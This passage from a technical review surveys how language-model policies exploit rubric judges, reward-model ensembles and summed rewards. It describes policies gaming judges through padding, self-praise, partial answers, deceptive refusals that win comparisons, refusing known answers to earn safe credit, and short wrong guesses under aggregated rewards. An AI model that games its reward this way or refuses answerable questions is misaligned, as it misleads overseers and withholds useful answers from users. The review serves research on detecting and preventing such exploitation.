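|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 30.0 | 40.3% |
| One pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 29.1 | 42.2% |
| One pair from a strong model | 26.5% | 31.6 | 45.8% |
| Four pairs from a strong model | 31.4% | 33.5 | 49.2% |
| Four pairs from 16 strong models | 34.4% | 35.1 | 47.9% |

Ties count as mistakes in the last column, which is why its values stay below 50%. In finance, refinement raised the win rate from 37.2% to 49.6%.

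Repeatedly refining the rubrics on diverse answers also kept the reward useful for longer. In extended runs, policies trained on these rubrics declined only late in training, while those trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with one pair of answers, peaked early and then declined quickly.

The rubric format alone did not produce these gains. An ordinary judge trained on comparisons of the policy's own answers led to a win rate of 26.8% and a HealthBench score of 30.4, slightly better than the unrefined rubric. Adding comparisons of a strong model's answers raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score unchanged, so the judge may have learned style from them. The refined rubric did better on both measures, but it used 16 strong models and a more capable judge. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also decided the wins, so the HealthBench scores are more reliable evidence.

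### False credit from the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues used judges that marked each criterion separately and explained each mark, whereas the rubric-guided judges that Liu, Yu and colleagues tested gave one overall score. Mahmoud's team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same responses.

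To separate learning from exploitation, they looked only at newly credited criteria, which the judge marks as met now but did not at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = Σ wₖNₖJₖ / Σ wₖNₖ.

Here Nₖ is 1 if the judge newly credits criterion k, and Jₖ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

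| Judge and subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | 39% → 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 63% → 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rates start far above the error rates in the middle column, probably because new credits include many borderline cases that the judge scores inconsistently. The trend is therefore better evidence of exploitation than the level. But a rising rate could also mean that real improvements had run out while errors continued as before. Scores from outside the training set-up suggest that the policy got modestly worse. With the weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. It lost about a fifth of the gain, though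 the figure in the paper's text is a quarter. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9 and ended at 31.6.

Using a larger policy did not prevent exploitation. With the weak judge on medical questions, the exploitation rates of policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and ended about 25 percentage points higher, although the panel gave the larger policies better scores.

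Requiring unanimous rejection should make these rates conservative, but the panel is not clearly more accurate than the strong judge. When medical and science experts labelled a separate set of answers, gpt-oss-120b matched their labels about as well as the panel members did, with scores of around 80 out of 100. GPT-4o-mini scored about four to six points lower. Some of the 15–28% may therefore be the panel's mistakes, though such mistakes less easily explain the steady rise under the weak judge.

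Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three kinds. The examples here are invented, using the question about the girl's eye.

| Kind of false credit | Share | Example of a criterion | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a requirement counts as all of it | 36.0% | Links both the eye pain and the decongestants to a sinus infection | A response that explains only the pain |
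| Something implied counts as stated | 34.6% | Says that urgent imaging must confirm the diagnosis | A response that calls the case an emergency |
| Something related counts as the exact point | 29.4% | Traces the double vision to the nerve that turns the eye outward | A response that blames the optic nerve |

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. About a third of all the false credits involved a criterion with two requirements, only one of which the response met. Developers could prevent many of these errors by having the judge check each requirement separately, as the rubric-writing instructions in *Chasing the Tail* recommend. The reward can still require both to be met. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*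 (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies judge errors by giving judges known biases.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that doesn't require a judge. This measure, the self-internalization gap, compares the policy's outputs with and without access to the rubric.

At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the same policy finds those responses with and without the rubric in view:

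gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with it.

If the policy gives a typical token a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log 0.4 − log 0.5, or about −0.22. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

This works because the model can already meet most of the criteria when it sees the rubric, so the responses it writes that way are a good target. On medical questions, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 with the rubric in view and 0.25 without it. Training against the weak judge raised the score without the rubric to a peak of only 0.38, while the score with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83.

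In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training reward was still rising. In the medical runs, across the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's best value would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the highest, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when stopping at the highest training reward. Both losses are small, so the gap is perhaps more useful as a warning that the policy has stopped learning from the judge.

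The gap measures only whether the policy has absorbed the rubric it was given, so it can't be used to detect a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving through the last checkpoint, even though judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the original model to that checkpoint.

### What rubrics leave out

Mahmoud and colleagues compared that last checkpoint with the original model on 500 medical questions. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7, and the researchers repeated this on HealthBench questions.

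| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −0.24 |

A better judge reduced this damage but did not eliminate it. In a version of the test that used only GPT-5.4, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 points after training with the strong one. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31 points.

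The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward a response for what it includes. Presence criteria, which a response meets by containing something such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the rubrics by weight. Absence criteria, which ask for a response without errors or other faults, made up only 8.6%. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

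Responses nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. But when the policy met more presence criteria on a given question, the proportion of its claims that were false hardly changed, so it made more errors mainly because it made more claims. The panel's instructions tied the correctness score to the number of errors and ranked a long answer with several mistakes below a short accurate one. That is reasonable for medical advice, but it means some of the measured loss in accuracy is due to longer responses.

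*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also had judges compare trained and untrained models without seeing the rubric, and the results varied by subject and judge. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of clear verdicts and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model. In science, DeepSeek preferred the trained model 99% of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one 90% of the time. So a rubric full of presence criteria doesn't always make answers worse, and a single judge without the rubric can't reliably determine whether it has.

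The medical failures are easy to recognise. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", one trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

### Criteria that penalize faults

Some methods change the rubric or how training uses it. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins, and *Rubric Dropout* leaves out random criteria at each training step. When too many criteria reward a response for including something, a more obvious response is to add penalties for faults.

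Penalties can work against a specific fault. The two criteria that He and colleagues added to their rubrics stopped a policy from praising its own answers. But in *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that general penalties did little to reduce padding. They trained a Qwen2.5 policy on medical questions with several rewards and used GPT-5.4 to evaluate the results.

| Reward | Rubric coverage | Sentences both necessary and correct | Preferred to the original model | Length in characters |
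|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| With two added criteria, against padding and errors | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| With heavier weights on absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| FORK, which charges for every sentence | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

In one example, the policy trained on the ordinary rubric answered a question about coughing, signed off with "Stay well!", then answered it again several times at greater length. The added criterion against padding required every part of a response to be necessary. A response fails this criterion with its first unnecessary sentence, so adding more brings no further penalty, which is probably why the criterion had so little effect. Self-praise is different because a policy can easily leave it out.

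FORK makes each extra sentence count. Every criterion has one unit of credit, which the method divides equally among the sentences that help to meet it. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold set by the judge, so four sentences making the same point get only a quarter of a unit each. Precision P is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and C is the ordinary rubric score. With equal emphasis on the two, the reward is

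2PC / (P + C).

Suppose an answer has 20 sentences, ten of them necessary and correct, and covers 60% of the rubric. Its reward is 0.55. The policy then adds 20 more sentences, two of them useful, which raises coverage to 70%. Precision drops from 0.5 to 0.3 and the reward falls to 0.42, whereas the ordinary rubric would have rewarded the addition.

GPT-5.4's evaluation instructions favoured concise answers, but FORK also did well under different instructions, with a win rate of 84.8%. On 1–7 ratings, it raised completeness from the original model's 4.83 to 5.73, while factual correctness barely changed (from 4.90 to 4.81). A policy might still learn to exploit FORK in longer training. The training judge agreed only moderately with stronger models about which sentences were necessary (a correlation of 0.53, measured when it judged sentences directly, without the credit system).

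*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* likewise found that changing the weights was not enough. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless tests, but appropriateness ended at 25.3, compared with 26.0 under the original weights. Failure clauses worked better. Each clause cancels the credit for a whole group of criteria if the response commits a named fault, such as delaying urgent care. Before training, adding a needless high-risk test to an answer barely changed its ordinary reward (+0.3 points) but lowered its reward with failure clauses by 5.8 points. The effect after training was smaller. Removing most of the clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs.

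*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, lets one confirmed fault cancel the credit for the answer and for every positive criterion. The policy can't make up for the fault by meeting more of the positive criteria. But a good response also loses all of that credit if the judge wrongly finds a fault, so this rule suits only faults that the judge can identify reliably.

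A policy can also learn as much from penalties as from positive criteria. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which applies criteria to individual reasoning steps, training on faults alone gave an average accuracy of 72.0%, compared with 71.4% for recommended steps alone and 72.5% for every kind of criterion together. Mistakes in reasoning are probably easier to name in advance than the faults of an open-ended answer, but weak answers may help developers find those faults. When GPT-4.1 refined rubrics for *Chasing the Tail*, 56.5% of the new penalties and prohibitions came from comparing the weaker model's answers.

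Heavy penalties on faults, like penalties on false claims, can make a blank response the safest one. If an answer earns four points for its merits and loses five for its faults, a policy scores higher by writing nothing. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a similar failure, in which a policy scores well on safety by refusing reasonable requests. Some formulas, including the one in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, raise negative totals to zero. The blank response then ties with the faulty one, but the policy has no reason to prefer an answer with slightly more faults than merits to one that is much worse.

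## Combining formats so that their errors do not coincide

A blank response can be the safest choice under a rubric full of penalties, but it would lose almost any pairwise comparison with a real answer. If a developer scores every response both ways and combines the results, the policy has less to gain from writing nothing. Adding formats helps only if a trick that earns false credit in one earns little in the others, so the benefit depends on how often the formats make the same mistake.

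### How correlation limits the benefit of averaging

Suppose n channels each measure quality with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two channels have correlation c. The sum of the errors has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)cσ². Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the average:

σ²[c + (1 − c)/n].

Averaging four channels, each with error variance σ², gives an error variance of 0.25σ² if their errors are unrelated and 0.85σ² if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Adding channels reduces only the part of the error that they don't share, so at a correlation of 0.8 even a thousand channels leave an error variance above 0.8σ².

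*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) derives how correlation between models' errors affects their pooled accuracy when they choose between two answers, assuming normally distributed errors. By this formula, if four models are each right 84% of the time and their errors are uncorrelated, pooling their scores raises accuracy to 98%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, pooling raises it to only 86%.

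The same arithmetic gives the number of independent votes that a panel of n judges is worth, n / [1 + (n − 1)c], where c is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

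On two similar datasets and a benchmark of pairwise preferences, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, though a developer would need an answer key to identify that judge. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped. At the same correlation, a panel of three judges, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used as their gold reward, would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes.

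### Why training favours shared errors

The formula describes random errors, which lower a score as often as they raise it, but training reinforces whatever raises the reward. A trick that adds 2 points to one of four channels raises the average by 0.5, while a trick that adds only 1 point to each of the four raises it by 1. The policy therefore gains twice as much from the smaller error that all four channels share.

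A low correlation between the formats' errors on the starting policy's responses is only mildly reassuring. Those responses may contain few of the errors the formats share, and training will make such errors more common if the policy ever samples them.

### What ensembles of reward models achieved

Researchers first tested this idea by combining several judges of the same format. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models from the same pretrained model on the same comparisons. The five differed only in the random starting values of their scoring layer and the order of their training data. A larger reward model supplied the labels and the gold reward, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In some runs, Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

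They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, all three rules ended with a higher gold reward than a typical single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging still led to overoptimization, but the two more cautious rules did not.

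In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization and, with a small KL penalty, prevented it. Preventing it with a single reward model took a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. These gains are large given how little the reward models differ, which suggests that much of a small reward model's error comes from chance in its training.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons and found less encouraging results. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times to make 25 reward models. These were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they ranked different ones highest more than half the time.

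Ensembles of reward models worked better when the models came from different pretraining runs than when they shared one. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. Combining models that shared a pretraining run helped less because each model also overrated the responses the others scored highest.

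Ensemble members that were pretrained separately still shared some errors. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members learned the same weak associations from the data and extended them in the same direction once the policy's responses no longer resembled that data.

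*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as an ensemble grows, the policy converges on the one that is best under the members' average reward. That average equals the true reward only if the members' errors cancel. If they share a bias, adding members makes the policy converge more reliably on the one that is best under the biased reward.

### One judge trained on comparisons and ratings

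Judges trained on two different formats should make more varied errors than judges trained on one format with different seeds. But when Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores of a comparison judge and a separate rating judge, the weaker rating judge lowered the combined score's performance in best-of-n sampling. Their remedy, SMORM, trains one model on both formats. The model turns a response into a list of numbers, which two small scoring layers share. One layer learns from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, and the other learns, by squared error, to predict people's ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

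In the main experiment, both the judge and the policy were Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The judge learned from about 80,000 comparisons, plus ratings of responses from the same comparisons. The prompts for the policy came from a different collection, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on that collection supplied the gold reward. Zhang and colleagues chose the best of up to 405 responses, which reaches a KL distance of about 5, and also ran reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

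| Judge | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| GRM: comparisons, with text generation as a second task | Falls | Rises |
| ODIN: comparisons, with length scored separately | Rises modestly | Falls |
| Separate comparison and rating judges, averaged | Rises, but less than with the comparison judge alone | Rises steadily |
| SMORM | Rises most | Rises most |

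SMORM had a similar advantage when the policy's prompts came from the same collection as the judge's training data. In that setting, the gold reward under an ordinary comparison judge fell in best-of-n sampling with Gemma, and rose and then fell in reinforcement learning. Under SMORM, it kept rising. GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, preferred the SMORM policy's answers in 75.7% of cases and those of the policy trained with the comparison judge in 23.8%. With a stronger judge model, Mistral 7B, and unfamiliar prompts, the ordinary comparison judge showed no clear overoptimization, so there was less of it for SMORM to prevent.

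Joint training also improved the weak rating judge. With 40,000 comparisons and Gemma as the base, a judge trained only on ratings scored 55.8 on RewardBench, compared with 64.2 for one trained only on comparisons. In the joint model, the rating layer scored 65.4 and the comparison layer 71.0.

This is the best evidence that comparisons and ratings complement each other, but it doesn't show that one format catches exploits of the other. During policy training, the comparison layer's score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the ratings. If the ratings had helped by correcting mistakes in the comparison score, removing them should have made the results worse. The ratings seem to have helped earlier, by changing which features of a response the shared model learned to detect.

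Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this. If comparisons and ratings broadly agree in the training data, a response with comparison score s has an average predicted rating of at least cs − ε, for some constants c and ε. A policy that raises the comparison score therefore also raises this lower bound. But ε can be too large for the bound to be informative, and the bound applies to the model's predicted ratings, which may be wrong.

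The same limitation affects the analysis of what each policy learned. Under the ordinary comparison judge, scores for complexity and verbosity rose, while those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. Under SMORM, all five rose. These scores came from SMORM's own rating layer, so they are better evidence of the comparison judge's flaws than of improvement in the SMORM policy.

### Testing whether errors coincide

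Developers can estimate how far their formats share errors before combining them:

1. Collect responses that earned false credit. Good sources are earlier training runs against each format alone, and high scorers from best-of-n sampling that a trusted check rejects.
2. Score every response in every format.
3. Count a response as passing a format if it scores above a typical honest answer to the same prompt.
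4. Compare the number that pass every format with the number expected if the errors were unrelated.

Suppose a developer collects 200 bad responses, of which 60% pass a comparison judge, 50% pass a rubric judge and 40% pass a span detector. If the errors were unrelated, 24 responses (12%) would pass all three. At most 80 could, because only 80 pass the span detector, so if 70 pass all three, the formats share most of their weaknesses. The collection needs exploits from training runs against each format, because a response that a policy learned by exploiting the rubric judge will nearly always pass that judge, and only its results in the other formats are informative.

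*HARVE* (2026) made a related measurement within one format, testing eight open reward models on pairs of a good response and a version altered to exploit them. On average, the models preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, but their weaknesses differed. When the altered version removed expressions of uncertainty, one model preferred the good response only 21% of the time and another 40%. These differences are promising for combining models, but the averages don't show how often all eight preferred the altered response in the same pair.

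For models that generate images, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, report the share of images that improve on every reward compared with a baseline, and the share that get worse on every reward. An average can hide losses on some rewards, because a large false gain on another can outweigh them. When they trained only on CLIP, a score for how well an image matches its description, it rose by 7.3% in 400 steps. Two scores based on human preferences fell by 2.8% and 4.4%, but ICT, another measure related to the description, rose by 6.2%, so a developer who had chosen ICT as the second channel would have had no warning.

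The test should also account for how often the policy produces each trick. Suppose self-praise fools all three formats but appears in one response in 1,000, while needless lists fool two formats and appear in one response in 20. If a trick earns a third of a point for each format it fools, the lists earn 33 times as much false credit in total at the start. Lyu and colleagues' findings imply that the policy would exploit the lists first.

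The policy may later switch to a different exploit. In four of their runs, the policy initially produced two junk patterns, and the judge accepted the more common one less often. The policy exploited the more common pattern first every time. In three of the runs, it started to exploit the other pattern 10 to 130 steps later and had largely switched to it by the end. So a rare trick that passes every format still matters, and developers should repeat the test on responses from later in training.

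### Which differences between judges matter most

Changing the feedback format changes some errors but not all. Tripathi and colleagues' style rewrites fooled pairwise judges far more often than judges that scored each answer separately. But the policy that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained against 0–9 scores learned deceptive refusals that also won pairwise comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, which is from a different model family than the judge used in training.

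Using judges from different model families seems to reduce shared errors less than developers often assume. In Kohli's panel, the judges' errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Rewording the instructions made no difference. Asking the judges to reason first raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. These were classification tasks, so the figures may differ for long answers.

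People's errors were less alike than the models'. Kohli estimates that ten annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. However, the majority view of the same annotators defined the right answer, so a mistake that most of them made could not count as an error. Human annotators' errors would be less independent if the policy had learned to mislead people, as it did in Wen and colleagues' study.

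The clearest evidence favours giving judges different information. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) trained two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Strict judges without a reference answer tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Republic, so the policy could earn more by refusing to answer. Llama, after training against one such judge, refused to answer 98% of the test questions about former capitals it had known, although none of those questions had appeared in training.

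The judges came from four different laboratories, but when one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges still led policies to refuse 85% and 95% of these capitals. When the researchers instead showed one judge the reference answer, the policies refused none of the capitals.

Strictness doesn't explain the whole difference. Yue and Vance also set each judge's threshold so that it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Two of the four judges still led Llama to refuse about 40% of the former capitals, compared with 2% when it trained on the answer key. A far stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused no such loss even though it didn't see the reference. It probably knew the answers already, which would make missing information the common cause of the other judges' mistakes.

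A rubric judge and a comparison judge that both see only the prompt and the response may add little to each other. A better second channel might run the code, search for the sources or compare the answer with a reference. It can also help to hide the policy's comments on its own work from a judge, so that they can't influence the judgment.

These experiments don't settle how much the format itself contributes. They vary the random seed, model, instructions or information, but they don't score the same exploits with comparisons, ratings, span labels and rubrics while holding those other factors fixed. They also don't compare model annotators with people on responses from a policy trained against several formats. The evidence that information matters more than model family comes mainly from short factual questions, and format could matter more when the main risk is a persuasive style.

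### Averaging, taking the lowest score or keeping a format as a check

When several channels score a response, an aggregation rule combines their scores into one reward. The table starts from a response that scores 5 in each of four channels. The last column uses Coste and colleagues' penalty for disagreement, with the weight that worked best in their best-of-n tests.

| Change in the scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
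|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One score rises by 2 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.13 |
| Three scores rise by 2 | 6.5 | 5 | 6.13 |
| Three scores rise by 1 | 5.75 | 5 | 5.66 |
| All four rise by 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Taking the lowest score removes the gain from any trick that fails in even one channel. But if three channels correctly register an improvement and the fourth misses it, the policy gets no extra reward for it, so the least accurate channel can end up controlling the training. The lowest score is also noisier than the average. If the four errors are independent and normally distributed, its error variance is about twice as large. When all four scores rise together, no rule in the table can distinguish a better response from one that exploits a shared error.

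Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between rules for combining scores. Averaging was usually the best or close to it, and taking the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives. There should be more reason to take the lowest score when channels use different formats, since a failure in one is then more likely to be informative. Taking the lowest score also requires all channels to score on a common scale. Adding a constant to all of a comparison judge's scores for a prompt does not change its preferences, but a low enough constant would make its score the lowest every time. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small training penalty that kept the two scores in each pair centred near zero.

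Averaging scores from several formats gives the policy more to learn from, but the policy can still raise its reward by exploiting any one of them. Averaging can also give poor results when every score is valid. On one task, Metz and colleagues' average of six simulated formats did no better than a typical single format.

Even a well-chosen second channel may only delay exploitation. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained an image generator on a test of whether the requested objects appeared, and the policy learned to leave out backgrounds. Adding a reward based on human preferences restored richer scenes and postponed the shortcuts, but they could still dominate after enough training.

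A developer can instead leave one format out of the reward and use it only to check the policy. Training then doesn't select for responses that fool that format, so it is a useful warning if the reward rises while the check's score falls. But the check doesn't steer the policy away from the exploit. It also becomes less independent if developers repeatedly use its score to choose settings and saved versions, because they are then optimizing against it themselves.

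The check must make different errors from the training judges. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with a prompted language model not trained on that data. They found more reward hacking with the second evaluator. Lyu and colleagues used a stronger check for mathematics, a program that compared the final answer with the reference. It agreed with a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 responses, and the other five were correct answers in the wrong format.

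The channel with the most independent information would be valuable both in training and as a check. Cost often determines which use it gets, since a developer may be able to afford careful span labels or web searches for a few hundred responses but not for every response in training. Reference answers are easier to divide between the two uses. Cheng and colleagues stabilized training with answers to only a tenth of their problems, so a developer with more answers than that could use some in the reward and keep the rest, on separate prompts, for checking.

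## How the rule for adding rewards together can be exploited

Even when every reward is accurate, a policy can exploit the total by collecting the easiest rewards and neglecting the rest. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained policies on mathematics with three equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had started to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn 2. Correct answers in the same style would have earned 3, but they are much harder to produce.

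### One easy reward and one hard one

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) explains this kind of failure with a simple mathematical model. It has two yes-or-no rewards, a primary one such as correctness and a secondary one such as brevity. The policy chooses among three behaviours: an easy one, the intended one, and one that earns nothing. The easy behaviour, such as guessing quickly, always earns the secondary reward and earns the primary one with probability η. The intended behaviour, working the problem out, earns both rewards with probability η. When it doesn't earn both, it still earns the primary reward with probability ρ. So η measures how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ measures how reliably the intended behaviour earns the primary reward when it doesn't earn both.

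Li and colleagues use η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9 in their main illustration. If the rewards are simply added, a guess earns 1 for brevity and an average of 0.1 for correctness, or 1.10 in total. Working the problem out earns an average of 0.91 for correctness (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) and 0.1 for brevity, or 1.01 in total. Training therefore drifts towards guessing, even though guesses are right only 10% of the time and worked answers are right 91% of the time.

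The drift towards guessing isn't obvious at first. Li and colleagues calculated the average GRPO update for a policy that starts by working problems out 45% of the time and guessing 5% of the time. The policy first shifts towards working problems out, because that beats doing nothing, and only later shifts to guessing. If correctness accounts for 90% of the true value and brevity for 10%, the true reward ends at 0.19, compared with 0.83 for always working problems out.

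They prove that GRPO ends up choosing the easy behaviour every time, whatever the starting policy, under any rule that

- treats the two rewards alike,
- pays more for one reward than for none, and
- never pays less when a response earns more of them.

The proof requires η and ρ to be below 1. It also assumes that the policy has only these three behaviours and that every update equals its average, with no sampling noise. It shows where training ends but not how fast it gets there, and in one slow case the takeover needs a million updates. The outcome is not necessarily bad, since guessing would be the right choice in this example if the developer really valued brevity as much as correctness.

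Giving brevity less weight is not a reliable fix on hard problems. If training followed the average reward, it would favour the intended behaviour whenever the ratio of brevity's weight to correctness's was below ρ, the policy's solve rate on the problem. That limit is easy to meet when ρ is 0.9, but when ρ is 0.2, brevity must have less than a fifth of correctness's weight. GRPO makes matters worse because it enlarges small differences in reward. Hard problems produce many groups in which all eight answers are wrong and one is short, and the short answer then gets the same advantage whether brevity is worth 1 or 0.001.

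### Paying the secondary reward only for correct answers

Li and colleagues' remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating, pays the secondary reward only when a response earns the primary one:

reward = R₁ × (1 + λR₂) / (1 + λ),

where R₁ is the primary reward, R₂ the secondary one, and λ sets the size of the bonus. The table uses λ = 1, as their main experiments did, and compares the gate with a plain sum and with taking the lower of the two rewards.

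| Response | Sum | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average for guessing (η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9) | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average for working it out | 1.01 | 0.10 | 0.505 |

Taking the minimum no longer rewards short wrong answers, but it no longer rewards long correct ones either, so in this model the policy has no reason to prefer working problems out. The gate gives it a reason. Li and colleagues prove that when the right reward is placed first, training converges on the intended behaviour for any positive λ, as long as honest work sometimes succeeds.

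They tested the rules on hard mathematics problems, with a secondary reward for answers under 200 tokens. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Pass@4 is the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
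| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

With every ungated combination of rewards in the table, the policy stopped showing its work and wrote only a guess. For example, when asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, a smaller policy trained on the sum answered 1 in eight tokens, but the correct answer is 4. With the gate, the larger policy's responses were 44% shorter than under correctness-only training, and its pass@4 was about five points lower.

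A second test imitated a flawed grader by rewarding negative final answers, which are correct for only about 5% of the problems. Under the plain sum, Qwen3-4B gave negative answers 100% of the time and its pass@4 fell to 0.041, while the gate kept pass@4 at 0.632. Giving the flawed reward 10% of the weight also protected this model (0.616), but with the same weights the 1.7-billion-parameter version fell to 0.040, so a developer could not have relied on weights tuned on one model for the other.

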